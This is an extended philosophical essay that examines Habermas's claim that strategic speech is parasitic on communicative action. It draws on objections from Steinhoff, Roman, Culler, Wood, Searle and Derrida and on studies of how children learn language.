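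Plot is mainly interested in politics, where the same speech may encourage some hearers and infuriate others. A candidate also needs to reach an understanding with a majority to win, and wants to win to act on that understanding, so reaching understanding is both her means and her end. Plot concludes that Habermas's two types of action leave no room for democratic politics. He cites the sociologist Hans Joas, who held that the distinction is defensible only as one between aspects of every social activity. Habermas did allow, on page 129, that a speech act which is communicative between two people may have perlocutionary effects on third parties at another "level" of interaction. This helps with a remark meant for one person and overheard by another, but not much with a speech addressed to everyone in the hall.

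Habermas counts indirect speech, or giving someone to understand something, as parasitic along with manipulation. Plot objects that the distinction between direct and indirect speech is not the distinction between communicative and strategic speech. Steinhoff goes further, arguing that a speaker always needs indirect, non-linguistic means to show that she is serious (p. 61). Nobody will believe someone who says with a broad grin and waggling eyebrows that he means every word, and people would throw away a firm's letters if they were typed on pages torn from a Donald Duck comic. Steinhoff infers that indirect communication is the original mode and that communicative speech is parasitic on it. His argument is a good objection to Habermas's long list of parasitic uses, but it does not show that strategic speech comes first, since a serious face openly displays the speaker's attitude and deceives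 nobody.

Habermas's best course is to restrict premise 1 to cases where a speaker pursues her effect at the expense of the hearer's agreement. He did something close to this in 1996, when he divided perlocutionary effects into classes and treated only some of them as strategic. *Emancipation and Rhetoric*, an article on the speech of social critics, instead keeps a distinction along Strawson's lines but adds an intermediate class of "communicative perlocutions", which share features with both kinds of act. With either change, Habermas would no longer have to count comfort as manipulation. But he would also give up part of his claim on page 122 that Austin's distinction by itself proves the thesis, because the distinction between illocution and perlocution would no longer coincide with the one between communicative and strategic use.

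### Influence without agreement

Premise 2 says that speech can influence a hearer as intended only if it is fit to achieve an illocutionary aim. Steinhoff's man who shouts in a foreign language is a weak counterexample, because his voice affects the hearer, not his words. Roman offers cases that are harder to dismiss in this way. In one, a teacher shouts "Be quiet!" at a noisy class. Two pupils do not realise that he means them, but they happen to stop talking. Roman says that the teacher has achieved his perlocutionary aim although the pupils did not understand his order as one. The teacher has got what he wanted, but he has not influenced the two pupils, because they stopped only when they had finished their conversation.

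In Roman's other version, the teacher really wants his colleagues in the neighbouring rooms to think he has the class under control. They cannot make out the words, but his tone impresses them. So he does influence people who have not understood his sentence. But they have probably understood something of the illocutionary act, because they are impressed by what they take to be an order. If they thought he was rehearsing a part in a play, the same noise would not make them admire his authority.

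Roman also reports an example from the philosopher Bruno Ambroise, in which a declaration of love moves someone mainly because of what she already feels for the speaker, not because of the act of declaring. The example shows that the illocutionary act is not enough to produce the effect, but under premise 2 it only has to be necessary. She would presumably not be moved in the same way if she took the words for a line from a song.

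Insults raise a different problem. Steinhoff points out (p. 57) that a speaker who calls someone a stupid pig has no prospect of reaching free agreement about it. The insult works because the hearer understands and rejects it, so it influences the hearer as intended but is unfit for illocutionary success in Habermas's full sense.

Steinhoff extends the point to lies, where it threatens the centre of the theory. Habermas defines the illocutionary aim as rational agreement, and elsewhere he holds that strategic speech acts cannot bring about rational agreement. A lie is a strategic speech act, so it is unfit for achieving the illocutionary aim. But premise 2 says that speech can influence a hearer only if it is fit for that aim, so if all of this were true, lies could not influence anyone.

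Habermas can escape this contradiction by keeping to what he wrote in 1981. On page 127 he says that a speaker with a hidden purpose has to achieve his illocutionary aim, which requires the hearer to understand what the speaker says and take on the obligations that come with accepting it. By this standard a believed lie is an illocutionary success. If the woman has not given notice but her friend believes that she has, he has understood her assertion and accepted it as true, perhaps for good reasons, even though she was insincere.

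This defence makes premise 4 doubtful, because if liars can fully achieve illocutionary aims, then achieving such an aim is not the same as using language communicatively. Habermas could instead say that the aim is only for the hearer to understand the words. Premise 2 would then be safe, even for insults, but the conclusion would be only that manipulators must make themselves intelligible. The difficulty comes from the double meaning of *Verständigung*, which the critics Jonathan Culler and Allen Wood would press.

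### Do honest speakers want results too?

According to premise 3, we can explain illocutionary success without mentioning purposive success. Steinhoff thinks this is hopeless. A speaker with an illocutionary aim wants to achieve it, and to achieve an aim is to succeed. Habermas himself speaks of "illocutionary success". Steinhoff compares Habermas's attempt to contrast communicative with purposive action to an attempt to contrast Indian elephants with elephants (p. 36).

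In a later essay, Habermas tried to say what sets illocutionary aims apart. Illocutionary success cannot be defined without mentioning language, whereas a cook can say what meal she wants without mentioning her methods. The speaker also cannot cause the hearer's agreement, because the hearer has to give it freely. Speaker and hearer meet as members of a shared world of language, so what they achieve is not a state of affairs in the objective world. Habermas had already called illocutionary successes "extramundane" in 1981 (p. 127).

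Steinhoff answers that the contrast with cooking comes from the way Habermas defines his terms. If the illocutionary aim is that this very utterance should be accepted, then we cannot define the aim without mentioning the utterance. But we could equally define a cook's aim as the success of this very stirring of the pot, and Steinhoff calls such aims "illoculinary". A speaker who says "It's raining" normally wants her listener to know that it is raining. If he turns out to speak only German, she says "Es regnet" instead. A person can also inform someone without words, as when Steinhoff imagines turning a friend's head toward an angry bull in the meadow the friend wants to cross.

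On causation, Steinhoff argues that reasons are themselves causes of belief. A speaker who adds another argument when the first has failed is trying to bring something about. A hearer does not choose what to find convincing, so agreement is not free in the sense that Habermas seems to need. A threat also works only if the person threatened believes that the speaker can carry it out, and nobody can force her to believe that. As for the objective world, a person who shouts "Look out, a car!" sees the hearer both as someone who wants to live and as a body that the car can hit.

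Together, these replies make it very hard to maintain that speakers who seek agreement are not pursuing results. Strawson's paper supports Steinhoff, because the openness Habermas borrows from it is part of an analysis in which a speaker who warns or entreats intends to produce a response in the hearer. Strawson dropped the reference to a response only for acts such as giving a batsman out or pronouncing sentence, since an umpire need not be addressing anyone in particular. Habermas could base premise 3 on such cases, but on page 129 he tells readers not to remain "fixated" on speech acts that institutions regulate.

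The parasitism thesis needs only a weaker version of premise 3, that we can explain illocutionary success without mentioning any purpose beyond it. To explain what a promise is, we may have to say that the speaker wants the hearer to rely on his word, but we do not have to say that people sometimes make promises to get into someone's house. To explain what a man is doing when he promises for that purpose, however, we do have to mention promising. With the weaker premise, explanation still runs in only one direction, and Steinhoff's elephants do not undermine this. But Habermas does lose the larger claim that communicative action is not subject to the standards by which we judge whether people choose sensible means to their ends.

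### From speech acts to communicative use

Roman challenges the remaining premise, premise 4, with an example. A man promises an attractive woman that he will help with odd jobs in her home, but his hidden purpose throughout is to seduce her. The promise is as good as any other, since she understands it and relies on it, and he keeps it. Yet by Habermas's definition the man acts strategically, because he conceals what he wants from her.

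Roman uses the case to extend an objection that Erling Skjei put to Habermas in a 1985 exchange in the journal *Inquiry*. If a speaker's private intention determines whether a use of language is communicative or strategic, the words do not, and it is hard to see how reaching understanding could be the purpose of language itself. Habermas replied that a speaker's choice does not alter the structure of language. The man can deceive her with his promise only because promises lead people to expect sincerity.

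Roman finds the reply inadequate. Perlocutionary success depends on illocutionary acts, but this does not show that strategic use is a perversion of communicative use. Habermas needs a further reason for saying that agreement is the purpose of speech, and Roman suspects that he gets it from his own moral attachment to argument. Roman may be right about this, but his objection does not depend on Habermas's motives. The honest helper and the seducer make the same promise and achieve the same illocutionary success. Since both uses share that success, it cannot be what makes communicative use the original one.

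Roman draws a similar lesson from rank. In one of Austin's examples, a man on a desert island tells another to go and pick up wood. A captain could have given that order on his ship and expected obedience without discussion, but after a shipwreck the other man may reply that he takes orders from nobody. Illocutionary success thus depends on social position, and people often obey by habit, whereas Habermas describes illocutionary success as a relation in which hearers weigh claims. Habermas can make some use of the example, since the man who refuses is contesting the captain's right to command. But a sailor on board who obeys without thinking has also understood and accepted the order. To count his obedience as agreement based on reasons, Habermas must say that the sailor could have asked for the reasons, even if he would have been punished for asking.

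Steinhoff's remark that deceivers depend on a hearer's belief is relevant to the same step. Even if the seducer models his conduct on an honest helper's, that is not enough for Habermas, because an honest helper might keep his promises only to protect his reputation.

Habermas distinguished speech acts from communicative action and criticised Austin for conflating them. He granted on page 129 that speech acts have a "relative independence", which is why people can use them strategically. He then added that speech acts must be "disengaged" from communicative action before they can enter strategic interactions. This assumes that they start out in communicative action, which is what he set out to prove. His only reason is that the meaning of what a person says always points back to communicative action. Austin's distinction does not establish that. It would have to come from the theory of meaning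 that Habermas turns to on the same page, on which understanding a promise or an assertion means knowing what reasons could justify it.

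## Culler and Wood: does speech presuppose an aim of agreement?

The literary theorist Jonathan Culler, in "Communicative Competence and Normative Force", and the philosopher Allen Wood, in "Habermas' Defense of Rationalism", both attacked Habermas's proof from Austin in issue 35 of *New German Critique* (1985). Smith (1992), in *Modernity, crisis and critique*, a doctoral thesis on Habermas and Charles Taylor, reports that they found the same flaw. Even if perlocutions depend on illocutions, it doesn't follow that strategic use depends on communicative use unless the distinction between illocutions and perlocutions coincides with the one between communicative and strategic use, or at least runs strictly parallel to it. Habermas had not shown that it does, and if he made the two distinctions coincide by definition, he would be assuming what he set out to prove.

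Culler supports his objection with the example of orders. If a speaker says "I hereby command you to leave" and the other person leaves, the command has succeeded by the same standard as any other attempt to get someone to do something. Smith replies on Habermas's behalf that a bare command is an illocutionary act but not a communicative one, because it makes no claim that the hearer could accept or reject for reasons. The reply is fair, but Smith concedes that Culler's criticism holds against Habermas's actual argument, which counted all illocutionary acts as communicative. On this account, only a validity claim makes speech communicative, so Habermas needs to show that speakers ordinarily raise such claims and seek agreement in raising them.

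### The normal case

Habermas's thesis that speakers always raise three validity claims applies only to speech acts that belong to action oriented toward reaching understanding. The philosopher Anton Leist included this restriction when he restated the thesis as one about all speakers and all hearers. On page 145 of *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas amends some of Leist's wording. He dislikes "required", for instance, because it suggests a moral rule, and prefers to speak of general conditions that people have to satisfy if they are to agree. But he keeps the restriction and explains that it excludes bare demands and utterances with perlocutionary aims. An utterance that lacks one of the three claims may therefore not be a counterexample, because it may not be communicative.

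On page 131 Habermas further restricts his analysis to speech acts under "standard conditions", which he introduces to ensure that the speaker means only what she literally says. This excludes irony, jokes, puns and make-believe, which he treats as derivative.

Culler objected that a theorist who calls some speech normal and the rest parasitic is expressing a preference he already had. In Culler's view, Habermas values truth, rightness and sincerity, so he treats speech in which people care about them as normal, and then finds that normal speech is committed to them. Culler saw in this a metaphysical impulse "to separate intrinsic from extrinsic or pure from corrupt". Smith takes Culler's article as representative of deconstruction, the style of criticism associated with Derrida, which looks closely at whatever a theorist treats as marginal.

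A theorist may start from a standard case but needs an independent reason for choosing it. A physiologist can describe a healthy heart before one with a leaking valve because hearts keep animals alive by pumping blood, and a heart with a leaking valve pumps less of it. Habermas can't appeal to frequency, since he admits that indirect and manipulative speech is common. His reason is that we can explain the other uses of language by starting from the communicative one, and not the other way round, which is the parasitism thesis itself. He may assume the thesis as a working hypothesis and see how much it explains, but he can't also cite the normal case as evidence for it.

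The leaflet that comes with a flat-pack wardrobe is a fairer test than irony, because nobody would call it a joke or a trick. "Fix the side panel to the base with the four long screws" has the form of an imperative, and Habermas recognises two kinds. A speaker who makes a bare demand relies on a penalty or a reward. A speaker who gives a directive, such as a flight attendant who tells a passenger to put out a cigarette, appeals to a norm that gives her the authority. The leaflet fits neither kind, since nobody will punish a buyer who uses nails, and nobody has a right to his obedience. He has reason to follow the instruction if doing so will make the wardrobe stand up and ignoring it may not.

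Habermas could treat the instruction as an implicit assertion about what makes wardrobes stand up. Its main claim would then be to truth, which a buyer can contest. Habermas could also appeal to a norm. If the leaflet were for a cot and gave no warning about loose screws, he would say that the firm ought to have included one.

Truthfulness is harder to find in a leaflet. On page 141 Habermas explains it as the claim a speaker makes for the expression of experiences to which she has privileged access. A draughtsman may have drawn the diagrams and left the firm, a contractor may have translated the captions, and a manager may have approved the result without reading it. A buyer who finds that the holes don't line up will say that the diagram is wrong. He is unlikely to say "You don't really mean that", because there is no obvious person for "you" to refer to. He could still accuse the firm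 of dishonesty, for example if it warned him that only its own brand of oil would protect the hinges when its engineers knew that any oil would. So people do expect leaflets to be honest, but this honesty concerns what an organisation knows and publishes, and has little to do with anyone disclosing an inner state.

Habermas defends truthfulness as a separate claim against the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, who wanted to rely on truth alone. Tugendhat held that "I am in pain" makes the same kind of claim as "He is in pain" when both are about the same man. Habermas replies on pages 150 and 151 by comparing complete speech acts. If a man's confession that he has been in pain for days is invalid, he is deceiving his hearer. If someone else reports this about him and the report is invalid, she has told the hearer something false, though she need not have meant to deceive. This is a good argument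 that insincerity is a distinct fault in people who speak about themselves, but it does not show that everyone who writes an instruction or a timetable presents himself in this way.

Habermas has a method for finding implicit claims, and he applies it to truth (p. 146). Someone who says "hello" asserts nothing but takes for granted that somebody is present, that things can go well or badly for this person, and that the person belongs to some social group. A hearer could question any of these, so Habermas concludes that even a greeting has a relation to truth.

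The method works, but it also finds truth claims in speech that Habermas would not count as communicative. A robber who demands the money in the till takes for granted that there is money in it, and the cashier can truthfully reply that it is empty. If raising a truth claim only means taking for granted something that could be false, strategic speakers do it as regularly as anyone else, so it cannot distinguish communicative use. A stricter sense, in which the speaker offers something for the hearer's acceptance and undertakes to give reasons, would distinguish communicative use, but people who say hello are not obviously doing this. Habermas needs the stricter sense for his theory of agreement but relies on the weaker one when he defends universality.

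Habermas also considers whether three claims are enough (p. 147), given that none of them matches Grice's rule that contributions to a conversation should be relevant. He answers that relevance concerns a contribution's place in a longer text, so a hearer can't settle it with a "yes" or "no" to a single speech act, and that at some social gatherings people are almost obliged to be redundant. Both remarks are true of conversation, but relevance matters more than sincerity in the wardrobe leaflet. A sincere and accurate history of the firm doesn't help a buyer hang the doors. Habermas includes truthfulness but not relevance because his model is one person speaking about something to another who is there to answer. Culler is right to the extent that this choice of model decides some of the results Habermas presents as features of speech in general.

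### Actors, poets and quotation

Culler's objection belongs to an older dispute about Austin's decision to set aside the speech of actors and poets as parasitic. Derrida attacked this decision in "Signature Event Context" (1972). He argued, in effect, that a bride's "I do" can marry her only because it is a formula that other people have used and will use again. If she invented a sound instead, nobody would know what she had done. But anything people can repeat, they can also repeat on a stage, in a joke or between quotation marks. Derrida concluded that the possibility of quotation is built into every successful performative, and that Austin was wrong to treat it as accidental and external to language.

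Searle answered in "Reiterating the Differences" (1977). He said Austin had only postponed discussing staged promises, because it makes sense to study real promises before pretended ones. Calling pretended promises parasitic means that they depend logically on real ones, and implies no moral judgement. Actors could not make promises in plays if people could not make them in real life. Searle also accused Derrida of confusing repeatability with quotation. Every word in a shopping list is repeatable, but the person who writes the list is not quoting anyone.

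Derrida and Searle can both be right. Real and staged weddings both need a repeatable formula, so Derrida is right that wherever there are weddings, they can be staged. But a society without theatre could still have weddings, whereas nobody could stage a wedding without some idea of what a wedding is. Staged weddings therefore depend on real ones and not the reverse, just as forgeries depend on genuine coins in Ryle's example.

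Searle's argument about fiction gives Habermas limited support, because fictional speech lacks the illocutionary force that strategic speech needs. An actor who promises another actor a loan on stage isn't bound to pay it, but a swindler who promises to repay a loan is bound, and his victim can sue him. Searle says in *Speech Acts* (1969) that an insincere promise is still a promise. In his argument that staged promises are parasitic on real ones, the swindler's promise is therefore a real one, and the argument would be just as good if every real promise were strategic.

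Habermas entered this dispute in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), where he accuses Derrida, in an excursus, of levelling the distinction between philosophy and literature. Sandler (2007), in *Habermas, Derrida and the Genre Distinction between Fiction and Argument*, argues that the accusation can be turned against Habermas himself, without siding with Derrida.

Smith draws on the same book for Habermas's answer to the charge that his normal case is arbitrary. Everyday language has to coordinate what people do, and it can do this only if they give the same words the same meanings. Two neighbours who arrange to move a piano on Saturday must mean the same thing by "Saturday" and "piano". In fiction, speakers are free of this requirement, and the usual consequences of their words are suspended. But they still rely on language that does coordinate. An actor who draws a dagger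 needs his colleague to know that it is part of the play, and a line in the play cannot establish this. Habermas later distinguished two functions of language, solving problems and "world-disclosure", by which he means letting people see things in a new way, as poems do. He thinks the second is possible only in a language that already performs the first.

Smith agrees that irony and metaphor could not by themselves coordinate a society's work, but he notes that a critic can ask why coordination should be the test. Coordination is a less partisan standard than the ones Culler complained of, because a group that can't arrange who fetches the water will go thirsty whatever its members think of truth or sincerity. But strategic speech can meet this standard too. A foreman who threatens to dock his workers' wages may get the piano moved sooner than the two neighbours do. The test is therefore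 a reason to put everyday speech before poetry, but it doesn't settle whether communicative use comes before strategic use.

Habermas also replies to the slogan, adopted by some deconstructive critics, that every reading is also a misreading. If that were so, he says, there would be no difference between understanding a text and misunderstanding it, and nobody could tell what the slogan meant. Smith accepts this reply. Habermas then makes the further claim that language games work only because they "presuppose idealizations that transcend any particular language game", and that these idealizations point toward an agreement that is open to criticism. But the reply to the slogan needs to assume only that readers can get a text right or wrong. A reader may understand a pamphlet perfectly and reject every line of it, and it is not clear why understanding the writer should require the idea of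 an eventual consensus with him.

### From understanding to agreement

Wood called Habermas's claim the *Verständigungs*-thesis. According to Smith, Wood took it from an early formulation in which the type of action aimed at reaching understanding is "fundamental to all speech", and observed that Habermas explicitly defended it only in the passage about Austin. The trouble is that *Verständigung* can mean either understanding or agreement.

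Habermas knew that the word "understanding" was ambiguous and chose the stronger sense. In his 1976 essay, translated in *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, he says that people who try to come to an understanding aim at an agreement that includes shared knowledge, mutual trust and accord with one another. Two people can understand each other's words without having any of these, as is usually the case with opposing lawyers.

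Habermas wavers between the two senses within three pages of the 1981 chapter. On page 122 he says that a speaker performs a speech act with the aim that the hearer "may understand and accept" it. On page 123 he says only that she wants the hearer to grasp what her words plainly mean. On page 124 he says that she succeeds only if the hearer understands her assertion and accepts it as true. The page 123 version makes it plausible that all speakers have an illocutionary aim, and the other two make it plausible that people with illocutionary aims are seeking agreement, but Habermas needs a single version that supports both claims.

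A speaker needs a hearer to understand her, but she doesn't necessarily want him to agree with her. A chess player can't beat an opponent who doesn't know how the pieces move, so she may teach him, but she doesn't want him to agree that she should win. The players do agree on the rules, just as a speaker and hearer have to agree on what their words mean, whatever they use them for.

Smith thinks that Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules support Habermas's thesis better than Austin does. Wittgenstein held that people who share a language must agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions. Suppose two carpenters define a metre in the same way, but get wildly different results whenever they measure the same plank, and neither sees any need to check. They don't share a notion of length. So understanding does involve some agreement about how things are, as well as about words.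 But this agreement is in place before anyone speaks, and nobody has to aim at it. A dishonest timber merchant can cheat his customers about one length because he already agrees with them about thousands of others.

An insult shows that a speaker can raise validity claims without wanting agreement. Suppose a man at a family dinner calls his brother-in-law a sponger. The brother-in-law might answer that he paid everything back in March, that this is no way to talk in front of the children, or that the man doesn't believe it and is only showing off to his new wife. These replies contest the remark's truth, rightness and truthfulness, which are Habermas's three validity claims. Yet the man, like Steinhoff's speaker who calls someone a stupid pig, did not want agreement. Habermas can, and surely would, classify the remark as strategic. But the fact that a speaker can be criticized on these three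 counts doesn't show that he wants his hearer to accept what he says.

A liar does want acceptance. Suppose a dealer tells a customer that a car has had one owner when he knows that it has had four. If she believes him, he achieves his illocutionary aim, but they haven't reached agreement in Habermas's sense, because agreement rests on "common convictions" (p. 120) and the dealer doesn't share the conviction he is trying to produce. The customer thinks they agree, though, and Habermas says that whatever comes about *manifestly* through outside influence cannot count *subjectively* as agreement. The dealer's influence isn't manifest, so for her the result does count. The lie fits Habermas's thesis much better than the insult does, because the dealer has to appear to be seeking agreement. Ryle's forger illustrates the same dependence through pretence, which can't explain speakers who don't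 pretend.

Smith credits Wood with working out that a hearer can recognise a strategic purpose without the speaker declaring it, so that it may not matter whether he declares it. Smith's own example is a politician who promises to reduce interest rates in order to win votes. It might harm him to add "and by saying this I am trying to get you to vote for me", but every adult in the audience already knows it. A voter may rely on his promise for a reason unrelated to his sincerity, such as her belief that he wants a second term and would lose it if he broke his word. She has then understood him and accepted what he said, and her plans fit with his. She never needed to believe that he was seeking her free agreement on the strength of reasons. He did give her something to reason about, but only in the way a shopkeeper does by putting up a price list.

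Habermas might do better with a weaker aim than agreement. On page 120 he writes that a speech act succeeds only if the hearer accepts the offer in it by taking a "yes" or "no" position on a claim. It is strange to accept an offer by saying "no", but if the offer is an invitation to judge, a reasoned "no" does accept it. A chemist who shows her hypothesis to a rival may hope he will find any mistake before she publishes it. She is plainly using language communicatively, though she does not want a polite "yes". On this reading the speaker wants her claims judged on their merits, whichever way the judgement goes. This answers the complaint that people often speak without minding whether anyone agrees with them, and it explains why a debate can be communicative even when nobody changes his mind.

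This differs from what Habermas says elsewhere in the chapter, where illocutionary success requires acceptance, and it doesn't cover every speaker. The man at the dinner table wants neither a fair hearing for the word "sponger" nor his brother-in-law's assent. The dealer would lose out if anyone competently judged what he said about the car. To show that these two depend on people like the chemist, Habermas needs an argument that does not start from what speakers want.

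### Knowing what would justify a claim

His theory of meaning is such an argument, since it starts from what a hearer has to know. Many philosophers of language hold that to understand a statement is to know what would make it true. A person can understand "It is snowing in Kraków" without knowing whether it is snowing, as long as she knows how things would have to be for the statement to be true. Habermas extends this idea to promises, requests and confessions, which are not straightforwardly true or false, by holding that a hearer understands an utterance when he knows what would make it acceptable. He calls the analogy distant (p. 132).

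For each kind of speech act he divides this knowledge into two parts (pp. 136–137), one about the content and one about the speaker's entitlement to the claim. Someone who hears a prediction that rain will spoil the holiday has to know what would make the prediction true, and under what conditions the speaker could have convincing reasons for holding it to be true. Someone who hears a confession of loathing has to know what it is to loathe something, and when a speaker can be taken to mean what he says and to commit himself to behaving accordingly. Reasons come into the meaning through the second part.

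Habermas uses the theory to move from understanding to agreement on page 142. He starts from the minimal sense of *Verständigung*, in which two people understand an expression in the same way. He says that a word's meaning is what it contributes to the meaning of an acceptable speech act, and that understanding a speech act requires knowing the conditions under which a hearer can accept it. Understanding even a single word therefore involves conditions of acceptance. To this extent, he concludes, understanding "already points beyond" the minimal sense.

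The claim that a hearer must know the speaker's possible reasons is a strong one. A six-year-old understands "It will rain tomorrow" before she has heard of air pressure, and a customer understands "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" with no idea how the courier company knows. Habermas can reply that a hearer needs only a rough sense of what would count as a reason, and that a child who thought the colour of the forecaster's tie justified the forecast would not have understood what a forecast is. This weaker claim is plausible, and it helps explain how a person who understands a sentence differs from a parrot that repeats it.

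Searle disagreed with Habermas. In a paper that Habermas commented on in *John Searle and His Critics* (1991), Searle separated meaning from communication. For Searle, a speaker means something by her words when she intends them to represent how things are, or how someone is to make them. She communicates if she also intends a hearer to recognise this. A man who writes "Rain all day" in a diary he keeps locked in a drawer means something without trying to communicate it, let alone to reach agreement.

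Searle can answer the step on page 142 with distinctions he had already drawn in *Speech Acts*. There he held that the illocutionary effect of an utterance is the hearer's understanding of it. Belief, compliance and agreement are further effects, which may or may not follow. Much as Habermas later did, he also included reasons in his account of assertion. One of his rules is that a person who asserts something must have evidence for it, or reasons for thinking it true. But he noted that a person can say without contradiction that she is simply stating a fact and not attempting to convince anyone, whereas it sounds inconsistent to say that one is *arguing* for something and not attempting to convince anyone. A railway clerk who announces that the 9.40 is cancelled should have grounds for the announcement, and an angry passenger may demand them, but the clerk may not care whether the passenger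 believes him.

If Searle is right, assertion involves reasons, but seeking agreement is part of argument, which is only one use of assertions. Habermas would say that the clerk has still given a guarantee, and that the passenger who plans to take the bus is relying on it. That is true, and it explains well why announcements are useful. But a guarantee is a commitment to give reasons if asked, and paid guarantors can make that kind of commitment without wanting anything from the other party except the fee.

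Habermas's account of bare demands also suggests that his formula is not tied to agreement. He says that a hearer fully understands a bare demand only if he knows why the speaker expects to impose her will on him, and that the penalties or rewards at her disposal explain this expectation (p. 134). Knowing what makes a demand "acceptable" then means knowing what would make someone give in to it. The 1981 formula therefore applied equally to reasons that convince a hearer and penalties that frighten him. It is tied to agreement only for speech that already raises validity claims.

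Elsewhere in *The Theory of Communicative Action* Habermas offers a way to strengthen the argument. He maintains that nobody can understand reasons from a neutral distance. To grasp a consideration *as a reason*, a person has to see why it would count in favour of something, and this means judging, at least provisionally, whether it is a good one. An anthropologist who records that villagers move their huts "because of the ancestors" has not understood the villagers until she sees what makes this a reason for them, and she can't see that without asking herself how far it would hold. So an interpreter has to respond to reasons as a participant would, with "yes", "no" or "not proven".

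Even if all of this is correct, a swindler raising money for a gold mine that doesn't exist satisfies it in full. He commissions a fake geological survey because he knows investors will ask for one. He makes the estimated yield of one shaft a little disappointing because he rightly expects a careful investor to distrust a perfect result. He probably knows better than an honest enthusiast what would justify the claim that there is gold in the hill. But he doesn't want the claim justified, or the investors to judge it soundly. He evaluates the reasons as a participant would, in order to defeat the other participants' judgement.

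Habermas moves from what a hearer must know about an utterance to what a speaker must want when she makes it, but the theory of meaning doesn't cover what speakers want. The swindler's investors have to know what a survey is for, and he has to know that they know it, but neither he nor they have to be seeking agreement. The investors want a return, and they study surveys to avoid losing their money.

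The argument establishes more than the trivial point that a swindler must make himself understood. A fake survey depends on real ones as a lie depends on sincere assertion. If Habermas is right that we understand claims by knowing what could justify them, then deceptive speech in general depends on standards of justification that do not depend on it in turn. A liar can't decide for himself what counts as a good reason to believe him. On this point Habermas's picture of language is more accurate than one in which speakers simply say whatever gets results.

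But having standards of justification is not the same as using language communicatively. The surveyor who writes an honest report may be working for his fee and afraid of a lawsuit, and the investors who check his figures are acting for their own success. Together they uphold a demanding standard of evidence, yet by Habermas's definitions they may all be acting strategically. To derive the priority of communicative use from standards of justification, he would have to show that people could not have such standards unless some of them, at least some of the time, gave and weighed reasons in order to reach agreement.

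## Could a language be used only strategically?

Another of Habermas's reasons for putting communicative use first concerns how people learn a language. In brackets on page 339 of *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, he says that his theory of meaning explains why we can learn to speak only under conditions of communicative action. He describes these as practices that show a learner what the people around her accept as valid, and when. On page 332 he uses the claim to support the parasitism thesis, since strategic speakers too must draw on a language they learned in this way. If he is right, no community could have used language only strategically from the start, because nobody in it could have learned to speak.

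The claim about how children learn language can be read in a demanding or a modest way. On the demanding reading, the people who teach a child to speak must address her as someone whose free acceptance they want. On the modest reading, she only has to live among people whose reactions show her which words go with which things. If a girl calls the cat a dog and her father says, "No, that's a cat," she gets what the modest reading requires, whatever his motive for correcting her. Habermas needs the demanding reading for his thesis, but the modest one is much easier to believe.

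### Naming the bottle

Steinhoff argues against the demanding reading on pages 58 and 59. A mother who holds a bottle in front of her two-year-old and keeps saying "here's the bottle" wants to teach him the language and enjoys talking to him. She is not trying to get him to acknowledge her claims to truth, sincerity and rightness, since he can hardly have those concepts. When he is older and speaks badly, adults tell him to speak properly, often in a threatening tone, and if they drag him to a speech therapist, nobody asks whether he consents. Steinhoff also doubts that anyone could learn a second language only by trying to reach understanding with people.

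The mother's lesson with the bottle is a good counterexample to the demanding reading but not to the modest one. The lesson works because she says "bottle" when there is a bottle there. If she also said it of shoes and spoons, her son would learn nothing, so he depends on someone who uses words reliably. She is also a poor example of a strategic speaker. She wants to change what her son can do, but she hides nothing from him and is not trying to get the better of him. The visit to the therapist is even weaker evidence, since adults can force a child to attend lessons in which the teacher answers all his questions patiently and honestly.

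Steinhoff's better evidence is Habermas's own concession that children learn demands backed by sanctions before they learn demands backed by norms. A toddler learns what "Don't touch!" means when someone pulls her hand away, and she may not ask why she should obey for years. Steinhoff infers that if "parasitic" refers to the order of learning, demands backed by norms are parasitic on strategic ones. Habermas therefore can't say that every kind of speech starts out communicative. But as the case of "grandma" showed, the order of learning doesn't establish conceptual priority in either direction.

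Children seem to tell the truth before they lie. In *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children*, Angela Evans and Kang Lee (2013) asked 65 two- and three-year-olds not to peek at a toy, and 80% of them peeked. Most of the two-year-olds who peeked admitted it, while denials were more common among the three-year-olds. Most of the children could not keep up a lie and revealed that they knew what the toy was. This fits Habermas's picture, but lying is a difficult kind of strategic speech, since a liar has to keep track of what the other person knows. A child who holds out her cup and says "more" is already using a word to get something from a hearer, without concealing anything.

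Young children are also very trusting. Vikram Jaswal and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, had an adult tell three-year-olds that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. With other children, the adult marked the wrong place with an arrow instead of saying where the sticker was. All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who were told the wrong place continued to be misled.

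Young children's trust in what adults tell them probably makes words easier to learn, because a child who questioned every label would learn few of them. But this trust is not what Habermas means by acceptance, because a three-year-old who keeps believing an adult after being fooled several times is not judging the adult's claims on their merits.

Habermas derives his claim about learning from his view that to understand an utterance is to know what would make it acceptable; he cites no studies of children. On this view, a learner has to find out what people accept, and she can do so only if they accept and reject utterances in front of her. Steinhoff objects to this view of understanding (p. 63) with the example of a secretary whose boss asks for a coffee. The secretary thinks that only a clause in the employment contract could justify the request, but later decides that custom is enough.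 The secretary understood the request before he changed his mind about what would justify it.

Steinhoff also argues that the view is circular (p. 64). If someone says "Close the window!", the reasons that would justify a command differ from those that would justify a request. So the hearer must know which it is before he can know which reasons are relevant, but on Habermas's view he must know the reasons before he can tell which it is. Steinhoff concludes that Habermas has made it impossible to understand speech acts. This goes too far for adults, who can usually tell from the speaker's tone and position whether they are hearing an order, and Habermas's view doesn't rule out such clues. But a child learning her first words knows very little about how people justify things, so she must first get some idea of what they are doing with their words from their faces, their gestures and what happens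 next. She can pick up these clues both from people who want something from her and from people who want her agreement.

In "Communication and Convention", the philosopher Donald Davidson considers a suggestion very like Habermas's, that nobody could learn a language without an atmosphere of honest assertions, commands and promises (1997, p. 106, in the Polish translation, *Komunikacja i konwencje*). He doubts this because children learn so much from games, stories and pretending, and because he thinks learning to speak can't depend too much on the luck of having honest and serious parents and playmates.

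His point about luck is better than his point about stories. A child can learn from a story about a wolf only if she can connect some of its words with things she knows, or at least with the pictures. But the children of swindlers presumably learn to talk as well as other children. Their parents may lie to customers, and to each other about money, but they still call soup "soup". A child needs people who use most everyday words reliably, and dishonest people do this too.

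### A village of liars

Suppose that everyone in a village always says the opposite of what they believe. If a traveller asks whether there is water in the well, they answer "yes" when it is dry and "no" when it is full. The traveller soon learns how to interpret their answers, and a child born in the village learns that people say "yes" when the well is dry. Since nobody who knows the village is deceived, we should say that "yes" means *no* there, and that the villagers are telling the truth.

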